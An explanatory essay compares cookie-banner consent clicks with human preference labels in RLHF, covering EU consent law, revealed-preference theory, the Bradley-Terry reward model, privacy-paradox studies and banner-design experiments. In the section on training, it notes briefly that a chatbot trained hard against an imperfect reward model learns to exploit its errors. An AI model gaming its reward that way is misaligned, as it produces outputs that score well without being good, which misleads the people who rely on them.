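# Stated and revealed preferences in cookie consent, and what they warn about human preference labels in RLHF

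## What a consent click and a preference label are taken to measure

European websites usually show visitors a consent banner, a notice that asks them to accept, reject or customise cookies. The banner on the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), a press release on simplifying privacy rules, lets readers accept all cookies or only the necessary ones. If a reader accepts them all, the Council records one click and takes it to mean that she agrees to cookies that gather statistics on how visitors use the site.

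Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people judge favourably, and it also relies on records of choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on chatbots. Someone asked whether the chatbot knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a current source. The rater (a person recruited, usually for pay, to judge AI outputs) preferred the Ramaphosa answer. A developer who trains on that choice concludes that the answer is better and that a model should produce more like it.

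The Ramaphosa answer is correct, but it is also longer, more cautious and more polite than its rival, and the record does not show which of these qualities the rater cared about. The Council's record likewise does not show whether its visitor read the banner. In both cases an observer sees a choice and infers what the person wanted. This is only an analogy so far. Evidence about banners does not automatically apply to raters, so each possible cause of a misleading click needs to be checked separately for preference labels.

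### Cookies and the legal meaning of consent

Cookies are small files that a website stores on a visitor's device and can read on later visits. Some keep a user logged in or store the contents of a shopping basket. Others hold an identifier. An advertising company whose code runs on many websites can read the same identifier on each one and join the visits into a single browsing history. This is what people usually mean by tracking.

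Article 5 of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, *Confidentiality of the communications*, covers cookies. A website may store information on a user's device, or read what is already there, only if the user has consented after receiving clear and comprehensive information about the purposes. Consent is not required for storage that serves only to transmit a communication or is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. A website can therefore store a shopping basket without consent, but must get consent to store an advertising identifier.

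What counts as consent comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes", which the person signals by a statement or a clear affirmative action. The European Data Protection Board (2020), in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679*, spells out what each word demands:

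- *Freely given* means that the person has a real choice and can refuse without suffering for it. A "cookie wall", which hides the whole page until the visitor clicks accept, fails.
- *Specific* means consent to a particular purpose. A cable company with permission to use viewing habits for film suggestions needs fresh permission before it lets third parties use them for advertising.
- *Informed* means that the person knows at least who is collecting the data, what they collect and why, and that she can withdraw.
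- *Unambiguous* means a deliberate act. Scrolling down the page does not qualify, and neither does silence.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, applied the last of these to cookies in a case about Planet49, a German company that ran promotional lotteries online. Its entry form had a box that allowed cookies unless the entrant unticked it. The cookies would track entrants on the websites of advertising partners, according to a case note on JD Supra, a legal news site. The court held that such a box does not produce valid consent, according to its press release on the judgment, *Storing cookies requires internet users' active consent* (2019). Pressing the button to enter the lottery does not produce valid consent either, because choosing to enter a lottery does not indicate agreement to cookies.

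That reasoning matters beyond the lottery because the court refused to infer people's wishes from a record of their behaviour. Someone who had never noticed the question could have behaved the same way. European law accepts a click as evidence only when it was made in the right circumstances, and whoever collects the data must prove those circumstances. The Data Protection Board concedes that the arrangement is under strain in practice, because people get so many requests that they develop "click fatigue" and stop reading the questions. In October 2026 the member states agreed a negotiating position that would exempt more cookies from consent. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks must wait for the European Parliament's own position, and the present standard stays in force meanwhile.

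### Stated preference, revealed preference and considered judgement

A survey on whether people want advertisers to track them across the web collects stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked. A log of banner clicks provides evidence of revealed preferences, which are what an observer infers people want from what they choose. When the survey and the log disagree, some people on each side of the privacy debate declare one of them the truth.

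A consent click and a preference label are both supposed to be evidence of a person's considered judgement, which is the verdict they would give with enough time, the relevant facts and an understanding of the consequences. Nobody observes this judgement directly. It is close to what the GDPR's drafters meant by "informed" and "wishes", and it is what a developer would most like from a rater. Survey answers and clicks can both fail to reflect it, because people overstate their concern for privacy when a question invites them to, and they click past banners when they want to read the news.

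A pairwise label, the record of which of two AI outputs a person chose as better, resembles both a stated and a revealed preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) classes direct comparisons between options as stated preferences, with some reason, since the rater is answering a question about quality and often has no use for the output she picks. But the training data keep only her choice, and the statistical methods applied to it treat it much as an economist treats a purchase.

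### Why economists trust choices, and why Sen did not

*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces revealed preference theory to a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson. Economists of the time explained behaviour by utility, a quantity of satisfaction that hardly anyone thought measurable, and Samuelson wanted to derive the theory of demand from observable choices alone. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1950 that suitable consistency conditions on choices recover everything utility theory had implied about demand. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices. Economists now use these tools to fit a utility function to observed choices and predict new ones.

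Working from choices also lets economists avoid taking a side in psychologists' disputes about how people decide. Another familiar argument for using choices is that a survey respondent can claim to love privacy without giving anything up, whereas a shopper who pays extra for it gives up money.

This case has a modest form, in which choices are the best available evidence of preference, and a radical form, in which a preference is just a pattern of choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that economists have largely not adopted Samuelson's radical form, though Beck finds that it still has considerable influence among them. The dispute hardly matters for banners and labels, which need only the modest claim. But that claim has to be justified case by case, because a choice on a banner can be poor evidence of preference even where a choice in a supermarket is good evidence.

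The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen attacked the inference itself in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) and sharpened his argument in *Rational Fools* (1977). In a passage reprinted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he observes that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, summarise his idea of what should be done and describe what he actually chooses. "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" Sen asks. He answers that a person with no use for distinctions between them must be "a bit of a fool".

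A visitor who clicks accept on a cookie banner is interested at that moment in the article behind it. The tracking may or may not harm her, and she may think that nobody should track anyone. The click records her choice, but her interest, her welfare and her view of what should be done could all differ from that choice without her being confused.

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that looking for inconsistency among a person's choices cannot reveal which are misleading without something from outside the choices, such as her aims or the norms she follows. For example, a guest might take an apple when the bowl holds two but decline when it holds one. The guest seems to have reversed a preference between an apple and no apple, but the choices make sense given the norm that it is rude to take the last one.

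### From a label to a trained model

RLHF starts from a language model that has already learned to predict text and that developers have then tuned on examples of good answers written by people. Such examples are expensive, and for qualities like tone or tact there is no single correct answer to write down. It is much easier to say which of two answers is better. The standard procedure, as Liu and colleagues set it out, makes use of that:

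1. The developer takes a prompt, such as the question about South Africa.
2. One or more models produce two answers to it, A and B.
3. A rater picks the better one, and the developer stores the pick as a pairwise label.
4. The developer trains a reward model on many such labels. This is usually a copy of a language model with its final layer replaced, so that it takes a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score.
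5. The developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that get high scores.

Raters give choices and the reward model has to give numbers, so step 4 needs a bridge between the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person chooses one output over the other:

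$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the probability that a rater chooses A is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because only the difference between scores matters.

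Training then adjusts the reward model until its probabilities match the labels as well as possible. The quantity it minimises, the loss, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen},i} - r_{\text{rejected},i}\big)$$

over the $n$ labelled pairs. In the example, a label for A costs $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31. A label for B costs $-\log 0.27$, about 1.31, and pushes the two scores towards each other. If 100 raters judged this one pair and 73 of them chose A, those pushes would balance at a gap of $\log(73/27)$, which is almost exactly 1. The fitted gap is just the share of choices on a different scale.

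Real datasets seldom have 100 labels for one pair, so the reward model has to pool information from labels on different prompts. Liu and colleagues show how this works in a simple model that scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features. Fitting the model amounts to a logistic regression on the differences in features between chosen and rejected answers. Any feature that helps predict which answer raters chose gains weight, whatever made them choose it. If raters reward caution in the answer about South Africa and in a thousand others like it, caution raises the score of answers that no rater has seen. This is the same method economists use to predict what people will buy.

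For step 5 the developer maximises the average score minus a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The prompt is $x$, the answer is $y$, the model in training is $\pi$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this step. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two models' answers have drifted apart, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. The penalty is there because reward models are imperfect, and a chatbot trained hard enough against one will learn to exploit its errors. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, still need the labels but train the chatbot on them directly, without a separate reward model.

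### The shared assumption, and what else can produce a choice

A website operator who logs a click as consent and a developer who fits a reward model to labels both assume that the choice reflects the preference. Neither has to assume that people never slip. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the standard model of an imperfect chooser, which they call Boltzmann rationality: the probability of an option grows with the exponential of its utility $U$ times a number $\beta$. For two options this comes to

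$$P(A) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(U_A - U_B)\big)$$

which is the Bradley-Terry formula with $\beta$ absorbed into the scores. At $\beta = 0$ the person tosses a coin, and as $\beta$ grows she picks the better option almost every time.

The formula allows for only one kind of error, in which people choose less consistently when the options are close but still pick the better one more often than not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that human mistakes lean in particular directions. They also cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that choices alone cannot determine what a person prefers. In the two-option formula, reversing the sign of $\beta$ and of both utilities leaves every probability unchanged, so the data cannot distinguish a person who reliably picks what she likes from one who reliably picks what she dislikes. Nobody believes the second description, but the reason for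 rejecting it comes from outside the data, which was Sen's complaint about consistency in another form.

*Aggregation*, a chapter in an online Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, uses the term "inversion problem" for the difficulty of inferring the cause of behaviour from the behaviour itself. Behaviour has many causes, so an observer may infer the wrong one. In the chapter's example, a smart pantry logs a user eating Doritos whenever they are in reach and infers a preference for Doritos, when the user would rather eat better and keeps giving in. A click or a label could likewise have at least five causes other than the preference.

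Choice architecture is the way options are presented, including their order, prominence, defaults and the number of clicks each one needs. A cookie banner can show "accept" in a bright colour and "reject" in grey. A rating screen has to put one answer on the left or at the top, even if the designer means nothing by the placement.

Effort, too, depends partly on design, since a website can put refusal behind extra clicks, a practice known as obstruction. But it also depends on the task. Comparing two long answers properly may require checking facts in both, and a rater near the end of a shift may only skim them. The Stanford chapter compares this to doctors, whose prescribing changes over the day as they tire, so a system trained on all their decisions would learn the effects of tiredness as if they were medical opinion.

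A choice can also misrepresent a person's preferences when it rests on a mistaken belief. Beck borrows the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado. Someone who infers that Sam likes wasabi will be bad at predicting what Sam eats next. The European Commission gives an example involving consent, in which a customer agrees to a film-streaming service's request for her political beliefs because she thinks she cannot watch films otherwise. A rater who wants a true answer makes the same kind of mistake as Sam when she chooses a fluent but false one, believing it is true.

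A person may also have no opinion and choose anyway because the screen asks her to. Survey researchers call the result a non-attitude. A related concept is the constructed preference, which a person forms while answering, based on whatever the question draws attention to. Some rating screens don't allow a neutral answer. Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture on RLHF, describes an eight-point scale that the AI company Anthropic used for early versions of its Claude models. It had no midpoint, so a rater who found the two answers equally good still had to favor one. Lambert adds that almost everyone then reduces such ratings to chosen and rejected, which gives an indifferent choice the same label as a strong preference.

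Finally, the people involved have different incentives. The visitor at the cookie banner wants to get to the page. The rater wants to be paid and perhaps hired again, which may encourage speed or agreement with a checker more than careful judgement. A user who asks an AI assistant a question for her own purposes wants an answer she can rely on. The rater chooses on her behalf but does not face the consequences if the answer is wrong.

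How much damage these errors do depends on whether they push labels in a consistent direction. When tired raters sometimes pick at random, the share of choices for each answer moves towards one half, but the better answer stays ahead, and its lead still shows with enough labels. When tired raters pick whichever answer looks more thorough, the error is systematic and does not average out, so collecting more of their labels only reinforces it in the reward model.

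## What people say about tracking and what they click

In May 2021 the Austrian privacy campaign group noyb sent draft legal complaints about consent banners to more than 500 companies. Its announcement said "industry statistics" show that only 3% of users want to agree to cookies, while companies use manipulative designs to get more than 90% to click "agree" (noyb, 2021). noyb's chair, Max Schrems, added that companies "openly admit" the 3% figure. noyb's project page about banners still includes both figures. If they are right, at least 87 of every 100 visitors agree to something they do not want.

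### Where the 3% comes from

noyb gave no source in 2021. Four years later it did cite one for a figure of about 3%, in a report attacking banners that charge a fee for refusing. There, noyb's *Pay or Okay Report* (2025) points to a field experiment on a German shopping website. Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, ran that experiment, but the 3% is not their result. They mention it in passing as the finding of a 2017 study of 300 people by the ad-blocking company PageFair, and they describe it as the share of users willing to accept marketing cookies.

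According to Digiday's *European consumers’ attitudes toward data privacy, in 5 charts*, PageFair surveyed 305 people who worked for publishers, advertising technology vendors and brands, and asked whether they believed users would consent to tracking. Of these respondents, 23% believed users would consent to tracking by first-party cookies, which the website itself sets, and 3%, or about nine people, believed they would consent to tracking by third-party cookies, which outside companies set. Two citations later, this guess by people in advertising was presented as a fact about what users want.

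The 2021 figure probably came by the same route. This is an inference, but the number is the same, and "companies openly admit" is a natural way to describe an industry poll. noyb's 2021 announcement also credits researchers at Ruhr University Bochum, where Utz worked, with helpful analyses of banners. PageFair itself got a very different number when it tested real requests. AdExchanger's *Post GDPR, how many will really opt out of personal targeting* reports that 21% opted in when the request covered a single provider.

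noyb has used other figures since, and they have problems of their own. In a letter to the UK's data protection regulator, noyb (2024) put the share who genuinely want personalised advertising at 3-10%, citing a survey about Facebook. The survey began as evidence for a lawsuit. noyb (2019) wrote that the aim was to prove that nobody had ordered advertising from Facebook, and reported that only 4% of users wanted it. The Austrian Gallup Institute (2019) accordingly showed people a passage from Facebook's terms and asked what kind of agreement they took it to be. The answers may be perfectly sincere, but they concern one company, and a visitor to a recipe website faces a different request.

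By 2025 the range had become 0.16% to 7%. The upper figure is again from the Facebook survey. The lower figure comes from one of Utz and colleagues' banners, which listed four optional categories of cookie with every box empty. Visitors counted as accepting only if they ticked all four boxes and submitted, which 2 out of 1,239 did. When the researchers ticked the boxes in advance, 84% accepted everything. The first result is no better evidence of what people want than the second.

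The other half of noyb's contrast has better support. Utz and colleagues obtained data from Cookiebot, which supplies banners to websites. In February 2019, months before the EU's highest court ruled out pre-ticked boxes in the Planet49 case, 98.8% of nearly two million users accepted when the boxes were already ticked. In its 2024 letter, noyb gave "79% or even 90%" for manipulative banners, citing companies that sell consent tools and have a reason to advertise high rates. The head of one such company, Contentpass, put ordinary consent rates at 65% to 85%. So a banner can get more than 90% of users to agree, but that is nearer the maximum than the average.

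This shows that the 3% figure didn't measure the share of willing users, though the true share could still be close to 3%. The most awkward evidence against the figure comes from a later study that noyb commissioned.

### What people choose when refusing costs money

Some websites, many of them newspapers, offer visitors two options: agree to tracking or take out a paid subscription. Critics call this "pay or okay". The European Data Protection Board suggested in 2024 that users should also have a third option, advertising without tracking. With further guidelines on the way, noyb commissioned an academic study of how people choose. noyb's *‘Pay or Okay’ study* (2025), the group's December announcement of the results, gives these figures:

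| What participants faced | What they answered or chose |
|---|---|
| An open question about companies collecting and analysing their data | About 2 in 10 agreed |
| "Pay" or "consent" | About 9 in 10 chose "consent" |
| "Pay", "consent" or "advertising, but no tracking" | 7 in 10 chose "advertising, but no tracking" |

noyb campaigns against pay or okay, so it had a stake in the result. Its announcement has rounded proportions and no sample size, and it does not explain how the researchers recruited people. A difference between 2 and 9 in 10 would survive ordinary sampling error in any respectable sample, but a sample full of privacy enthusiasts would be another matter. Still, the 2 in 10 hardly flatters noyb's own campaign, since it is more than six times the 3% that the group has repeated since 2021.

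Participants did not have to make any real payments, as noyb acknowledges, which matters most for the "pay" option. About 1 in 10 participants must have chosen it when "consent" was the only alternative, whereas the industry figures and academic research that noyb cites put the share who pay on real websites at about 1% or less. The news site Spiegel Online had 17,200 subscribers to its "pay" option and 20 million users, from which noyb calculated a consent rate of 99.9%. That calculation counts every non-subscriber as consenting, including anyone who saw the banner and left. People are evidently much readier to choose "pay" in a study than when they have to spend real money.

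This problem affects the third option less because choosing it would also be free in real life. It may have drawbacks that participants had little reason to think about, such as a newspaper earning less and putting more articles behind a paywall. When people could refuse tracking without paying, the share choosing "consent" fell from about 9 in 10 to at most 3 in 10.

All three results could come from people who never change their minds. Write $N$ for advertising without tracking, $T$ for tracking and $P$ for paying, and suppose that someone ranks them

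$$N \succ T \succ P$$

where $\succ$ means "ranks above". Given only $T$ and $P$, she picks tracking. Given all three, she picks $N$. Asked whether she agrees with companies collecting her data, she says no. A choice reveals only how the chosen option compares with the others on the menu, and on a pay-or-okay banner the only other option is paying.

Even that comparison is imprecise. noyb's 2025 report gives an average price of €3.24 a month for refusing tracking, compared with an estimated €0.24 that a publisher earns by tracking a user. A visitor who declines to pay €3.24 might have been happy to pay €0.24. Her refusal shows only that avoiding tracking on that site is worth less to her than €3.24 plus the trouble of opening an account and entering her payment details.

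Pairwise labels have the same limit. A rater may pick answer A over answer B when both are bad. The label trains the reward model to score A higher than B, but it doesn't indicate whether A is good or just less irritating than B.

### The privacy paradox

Researchers were comparing what people say about privacy with what they do long before the GDPR. People say they care about their personal data but then hand it over for little or nothing, a mismatch researchers call the privacy paradox. The experiments on it differ considerably and support different conclusions.

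Sarah Spiekermann, Jens Grossklags and Bettina Berendt (2001), in *E-privacy in 2nd Generation E-Commerce*, asked 171 people about their privacy preferences and then watched them shop online. An animated sales assistant advised them on products and asked them questions, some highly personal. Most participants had said that privacy was important to them, but most answered the majority of the questions, whatever their particular concerns. Changing the site's privacy statement made no difference to how much they disclosed. The questions came while people were busy shopping, just as consent banners appear while people are trying to do something else.

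In *The Privacy Paradox* (2007), Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne matched the two measurements more closely. They asked students which items on a list of personal details they would be willing to disclose to a company. About twelve weeks later, someone posing as a market researcher asked the same students for those details. The students gave away significantly more than they had said they would. The first of the paper's studies was small, but the comparison is unusually clean because intention and behaviour concerned identical items. However, it tests how well students predict their own behaviour, and a student who wrongly predicts how she will respond to a polite request has not necessarily misreported what she values.

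Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein put a price on privacy in *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013). They offered mall shoppers either an anonymous $10 gift card or a $12 card that would link their names to their purchases, so choosing the $10 card meant giving up $2 for privacy. Of the shoppers who were given the $10 card and could swap it for the $12 card, 52% kept it. Of those who were given the $12 card and could swap it for the $10 card, only about 10% did. When shoppers were instead asked to choose between the two cards, 42% took the anonymous card if it came first and 27% if it came second.

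A shopper with a settled view about whether her privacy was worth $2 should have ended up with the same card whichever one she started with. An observer would conclude that half of shoppers value privacy at $2 or more from the first group alone, but only a tenth from the second. Shoppers had money at stake, yet their choices still depended heavily on which card they already held. This weakens the familiar argument that choices are better evidence than survey answers because choices cost something.

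Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker (2017), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, used an experiment that offered undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $100 in bitcoin, and 3,108 took part. The researchers asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered some students a pizza to share with those friends in return. Students offered pizza were less likely to protect their friends by giving invalid addresses, including students who had said they cared about privacy. Students also had to choose a digital wallet for their bitcoin. The order of the wallets on the screen affected which one they picked, and their choices often conflicted with their stated preferences. When the researchers added reassuring but irrelevant information about privacy protection, students took fewer steps to avoid surveillance.

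The pizza result is partly about how students treat other people's data, because the addresses they gave away belonged to friends, who had no say. That weakens it as proof that nobody cares about privacy, which is how people often cite it. The findings about wallets and reassurance also suggest an explanation other than indifference, because neither of those changes offered the students any payment.

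### Cheap talk, distorted clicks or different questions

Perhaps talk is cheap, perhaps banners distort clicks, or perhaps the survey and the banner ask different things. A little algebra shows how these explanations fit together. Let $s$ be the share of people who agree to tracking in a survey and $c$ the share who click "accept". Let $j_s$ and $j_c$ be the shares who would agree to the survey's question and the banner's question on considered judgement, and let $e_s$ and $e_c$ be the net errors in each measurement. Then $s = j_s + e_s$ and $c = j_c + e_c$, so

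$$c - s = (j_c - j_s) + e_c - e_s.$$

If people understate their willingness to share data because survey answers have no consequences, $e_s$ is negative. If banners distort clicks towards acceptance, $e_c$ is positive. If the two questions differ, $j_c$ and $j_s$ can differ, and there could be a gap with no error in either measurement. The rounded figures from noyb's study give $c - s = 0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$, which is one equation with three unknown terms.

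People do overstate their concern for privacy to some extent. Far more people chose to pay in noyb's study than pay on real websites, and in the pizza experiment people set aside their concern for privacy for a small reward. But overstatement doesn't easily explain the gift card results. If shoppers were indifferent to privacy, nearly all of them should have taken the extra $2, yet half of those who started with the anonymous card kept it. Inertia may have held some of them back, but that would mean inertia was distorting their choices, which is a different explanation from overstatement.

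The gift cards are strong evidence of distortion, and website visitors' own accounts also support it. Utz and colleagues surveyed some of the people who had seen their banners and let them give several reasons for clicking. Of the 61 who had clicked, 44 said the notice distracted them from the website, 16 thought the site would not work otherwise, and 13 clicked out of habit. The survey also asked what would happen after clicking "decline". Of the 94 people who answered, 28 expected to lose access to the site, and 12 expected it to behave as though they had accepted. Someone with either belief has little reason to decline, however much they dislike tracking. The respondents were 110 volunteers out of nearly 83,000 visitors, so the proportions are rough.

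Yet manipulative design cannot easily explain the whole gap between what people say about tracking and what they click. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) found that users accept all cookies more than half of the time even without such design, whereas only 2 in 10 people agreed when noyb's researchers asked openly. The two studies had different participants, so the difference between these figures is not a reliable measure of the gap. Habit, the wish to get to the page, and a real willingness to put up with cookies on a particular site may all contribute to acceptance.

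Stated preferences also depend heavily on the question, so a single survey can support opposing claims about tracking. In 2017, the research firm GfK surveyed 11,020 people in 11 European countries for IAB Europe, the online advertising industry's trade body, and Digiday reports several of the answers. Only 20% were happy for third parties to have their data for advertising. When the question mentioned free content in return, 42% were fine with sharing their browsing data for advertising, and 69% would allow access to their browser data when the alternative was paying. Yet 77% preferred generic free content with a private browsing history to personalised content that required more access to their data.

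In a survey IAB Europe (2025) ran with the research company Kantar, 54% of EU consumers said they accept all general consent banners. The trade body has as much at stake as noyb does, but the figure is not absurd compared with actual clicks. Many people apparently know that they accept cookies and will say so, but they say no when asked whether they like what companies do with the data.

The legal scholar Daniel Solove (2021), in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, argues that the paradox does not exist. Surveys measure general attitudes, while the experiments record decisions about particular data in a particular setting, which mostly reflect how risky the disclosure seems. Someone can value privacy highly and still tell a shopping assistant her budget because she expects no harm from it. Solove considers it a plain error of logic to infer from this that she places little value on privacy.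 He thinks that people who take behaviour as the true measure and people who call it distorted are both wrong to accept that the attitudes and the behaviour conflict.

He argues well that one disclosure doesn't show a general indifference to privacy. The argument is especially strong for cookies, where a single acceptance may be harmless but a thousand of them add up to a detailed profile that the visitor never agreed to as a whole. It is weaker as a defense of clicks as evidence of what people want. Norberg and colleagues asked about specific details and still found a gap, though perhaps the later request felt less risky than the imagined one. In the gift card experiment, the data, the setting and the risk were the same for everyone, so a difference between general attitudes and specific decisions cannot explain why the choices moved from 52% to 10%.

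So a gap of 70 points could mean that 20% of people would accept tracking on reflection and banners mislead the rest. It is equally consistent with 90% accepting it on reflection and surveys drawing out complaints they don't act on, or with a true figure of 50% and errors in both measures. noyb argues in its 2025 report that a system is manipulative if its consent rates don't match users' true wishes. That test needs an independent measure of those wishes, and a disagreement between surveys and clicks doesn't show that surveys provide one. An experimenter can learn more by randomly assigning visitors to two layouts of the same banner. The two groups then have the same opinions on average and face the same question, so any difference in acceptance must come from $e_c$. This measures how far a layout can push people, but not which layout, if either, leads them to the choices they would want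 to make.

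## How banner design changes the click

Farronato and colleagues ran that kind of experiment on real websites. They recruited US adults through Prolific, a platform for paid studies, and had them install a browser extension that showed the researchers' own consent banner. When a participant chose an option, the extension looked for the website's own banner and gave it the same answer, so the click had real consequences on websites that asked for consent. Participants visited 20 assigned websites, from YouTube to a little-known weather site, and then browsed as usual for a week. The main analysis covers 563 people and more than 23,000 banners.

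Whenever a participant reached a new website, the extension picked one of six layouts at random. Each let her accept all cookies, reject all but the necessary ones, open a settings menu, or close the banner with an X. In two layouts, she had to open the settings menu to find one of the main options. Each person saw many layouts, so the researchers could compare her choices on one with her own choices on another. They fitted

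$$y_{ij} = \beta_d + \mu_i + \nu_c + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $y_{ij}$ is 1 if person $i$ made a particular choice, such as accepting, on website $j$, and 0 if she did not. The term $\mu_i$ captures her general tendency to make that choice, $\nu_c$ captures the category of website, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever remains. The effect of layout $d$ compared with a neutral banner is $\beta_d$.

In this table, the first number in each cell is for the assigned websites and the second is for ordinary browsing. The top row gives percentages, and the other rows give changes from the top row in percentage points.

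| Layout | Accept all | Reject all | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 65 / 61 | 24 / 14 | 8 / 22 |
| "Reject" only in settings | +8.3 / +5.4 | −17.8 / −9.4 | +3.9 / +1.9 |
| "Accept" only in settings | −46.4 / −42.7 | +19.3 / +8.6 | +23.3 / +30.2 |
| "Accept" at the top | +2.0 / +3.8 | −0.7 / −0.1 | −1.0 / −4.1 |
| "Reject" at the top | +0.3 / +0.4 | +1.4 / +2.0 | −1.2 / −2.3 |
| "Accept" at the top, other options grey | +3.5 / +3.1 | −1.7 / −1.6 | −1.2 / −2.0 |

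The neutral banner listed settings first, then "accept", then "reject", so it was not perfectly neutral. But putting "reject" first raised rejections by at most 2 points.

### Obstruction

Hiding "accept" had a much larger effect than hiding "reject", mainly because far more people accepted in the first place. Hiding either option reduced its clicks by between two thirds and three quarters relative to the neutral banner, both on the assigned websites and in ordinary browsing. To choose a hidden option, people had to click once to open the settings menu and again to accept or reject everything, which added about four seconds. This small amount of extra work was enough to put off most people, whether they wanted to accept or refuse cookies.

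Only some of the people who gave up on rejecting accepted instead. The layout that hid "reject" also moved "accept" to the top, so the researchers estimated the effect of each change separately. On the assigned websites, hiding "reject" reduced rejections by 17.1 per 100 banners and increased acceptances by 6.3, closed banners by 4.9 and choices of only some kinds of cookie by 5.9. In ordinary browsing, it reduced rejections by 9.3 per 100 banners and increased closed banners by 6.0. Acceptances rose by only 1.7, too small an increase to distinguish from chance.

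Earlier experiments on obstruction were small and had conflicting results. *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions* (Bielova, Litvine and colleagues, 2024) describes two of them. Nouwens and colleagues tested 40 US students and found that refusals fell from 45% to 23% when the option to decline moved to a second screen. Grassl and colleagues found no significant difference among 228 UK users.

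*Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, which appeared online in 2025 but is several years older, describes eight news websites invented by Grassl's team. Each website had a different combination of obstruction, visual emphasis and default setting. According to Bielova and colleagues, 94% of participants consented when they saw these manipulative designs, often called dark patterns. If hardly anyone was going to refuse anyway, hiding the refusal button could deter almost nobody. That probably explains the result better than the idea that British users don't mind extra clicks.

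Farronato and colleagues kept all these estimates in the January 2026 revision of their paper but dropped a claim about how common obstruction is. The October 2025 version cited Utz and colleagues as finding it in 78.5% of cookie banners. The revision cites the same work for a different figure, that 57.4% of major EU websites used at least one manipulative element. Obstruction is a form of manipulation, so it can't be more common than manipulation overall unless the two percentages count different things, and it is safer not to rely on the 78.5% figure.

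### Defaults and the X in the corner

A default, such as a pre-ticked box, determines what happens when a person does nothing. In Utz and colleagues' experiment, pre-ticking the boxes raised full acceptance from almost nobody to 84%. No layout in the US experiment had nearly as large an effect.

European law no longer accepts pre-ticked boxes, but every banner with an X still needs a default for people who close it. US websites usually treat closing the banner as acceptance. Farronato and colleagues note that regulators in Italy and Sweden treat it as indecision, while those in France and Luxembourg treat it as refusal.

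This default matters because many people close banners. In ordinary browsing, participants closed 22% of neutral banners and rejected cookies on only 14%. At the end of the week, the researchers showed them a banner and asked what clicking the X would do. Of all participants, 52.2% thought it would reject cookies and 21.7% thought it would accept them. The rest were unsure or did not answer. So when a website hides "reject" and a visitor closes the banner instead, she may believe she has refused cookies while the website tracks her.

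Farronato and colleagues used these beliefs to infer what people intended. They counted a closed banner as an intended rejection if the person thought closing it rejected cookies. If the people who closed banners had the same beliefs as everyone else, 11 or 12 of the 22 closed banners in every 100 would be intended rejections and about 5 would be intended acceptances. The researchers themselves estimate that 62% of users intended to accept cookies in ordinary browsing and 30% intended to reject them, compared with 63% and 30% on the assigned websites. People clicked "reject" much more often on the assigned websites, but their intentions were nearly the same, so most of the difference in clicks seems to come from how they refused.

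This method assumes that people close a banner because of what they think closing it does, but they may just want it out of the way. Some evidence supports the assumption. Participants switched roughly one for one between closing the banner and choosing the option they thought was equivalent, and those who said they had rejected cookies for privacy reasons closed banners about 9 points more often. Still, some people may never have wondered what the X did until the researchers asked. Their answers would then be non-attitudes, which are poor evidence of what they meant a week earlier.

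### Why studies disagree about visual emphasis

The layouts that changed only the order or colour of the buttons shifted choices by at most about 4 points. In ordinary browsing, putting "accept" at the top raised acceptance by 3.8 points, mostly among people who would otherwise have closed the banner. Making the other buttons grey as well had no measurable further effect on acceptance.

Even so, many websites use visual emphasis. *Senseful Consense* (2026), a paper about plain-language banners, cites an analysis of the 500 top German websites. Of those that offered a "reject" option, 86% used visual cues to steer people towards accepting. A gain of 3 or 4 points may well be worthwhile for a website with millions of visitors, particularly if it costs nothing.

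Other experiments had mixed results. In Utz and colleagues' study, about 79% of German visitors accepted when the banner highlighted "accept", compared with 72% with a neutral one. Bielova and colleagues note, however, that the study did not test this difference for statistical significance. Grassl's team found no significant effect. Bielova's own team, working with the French data protection authority, tested six banners on 3,947 people in France and found that highlighting "decline" substantially affected their decisions.

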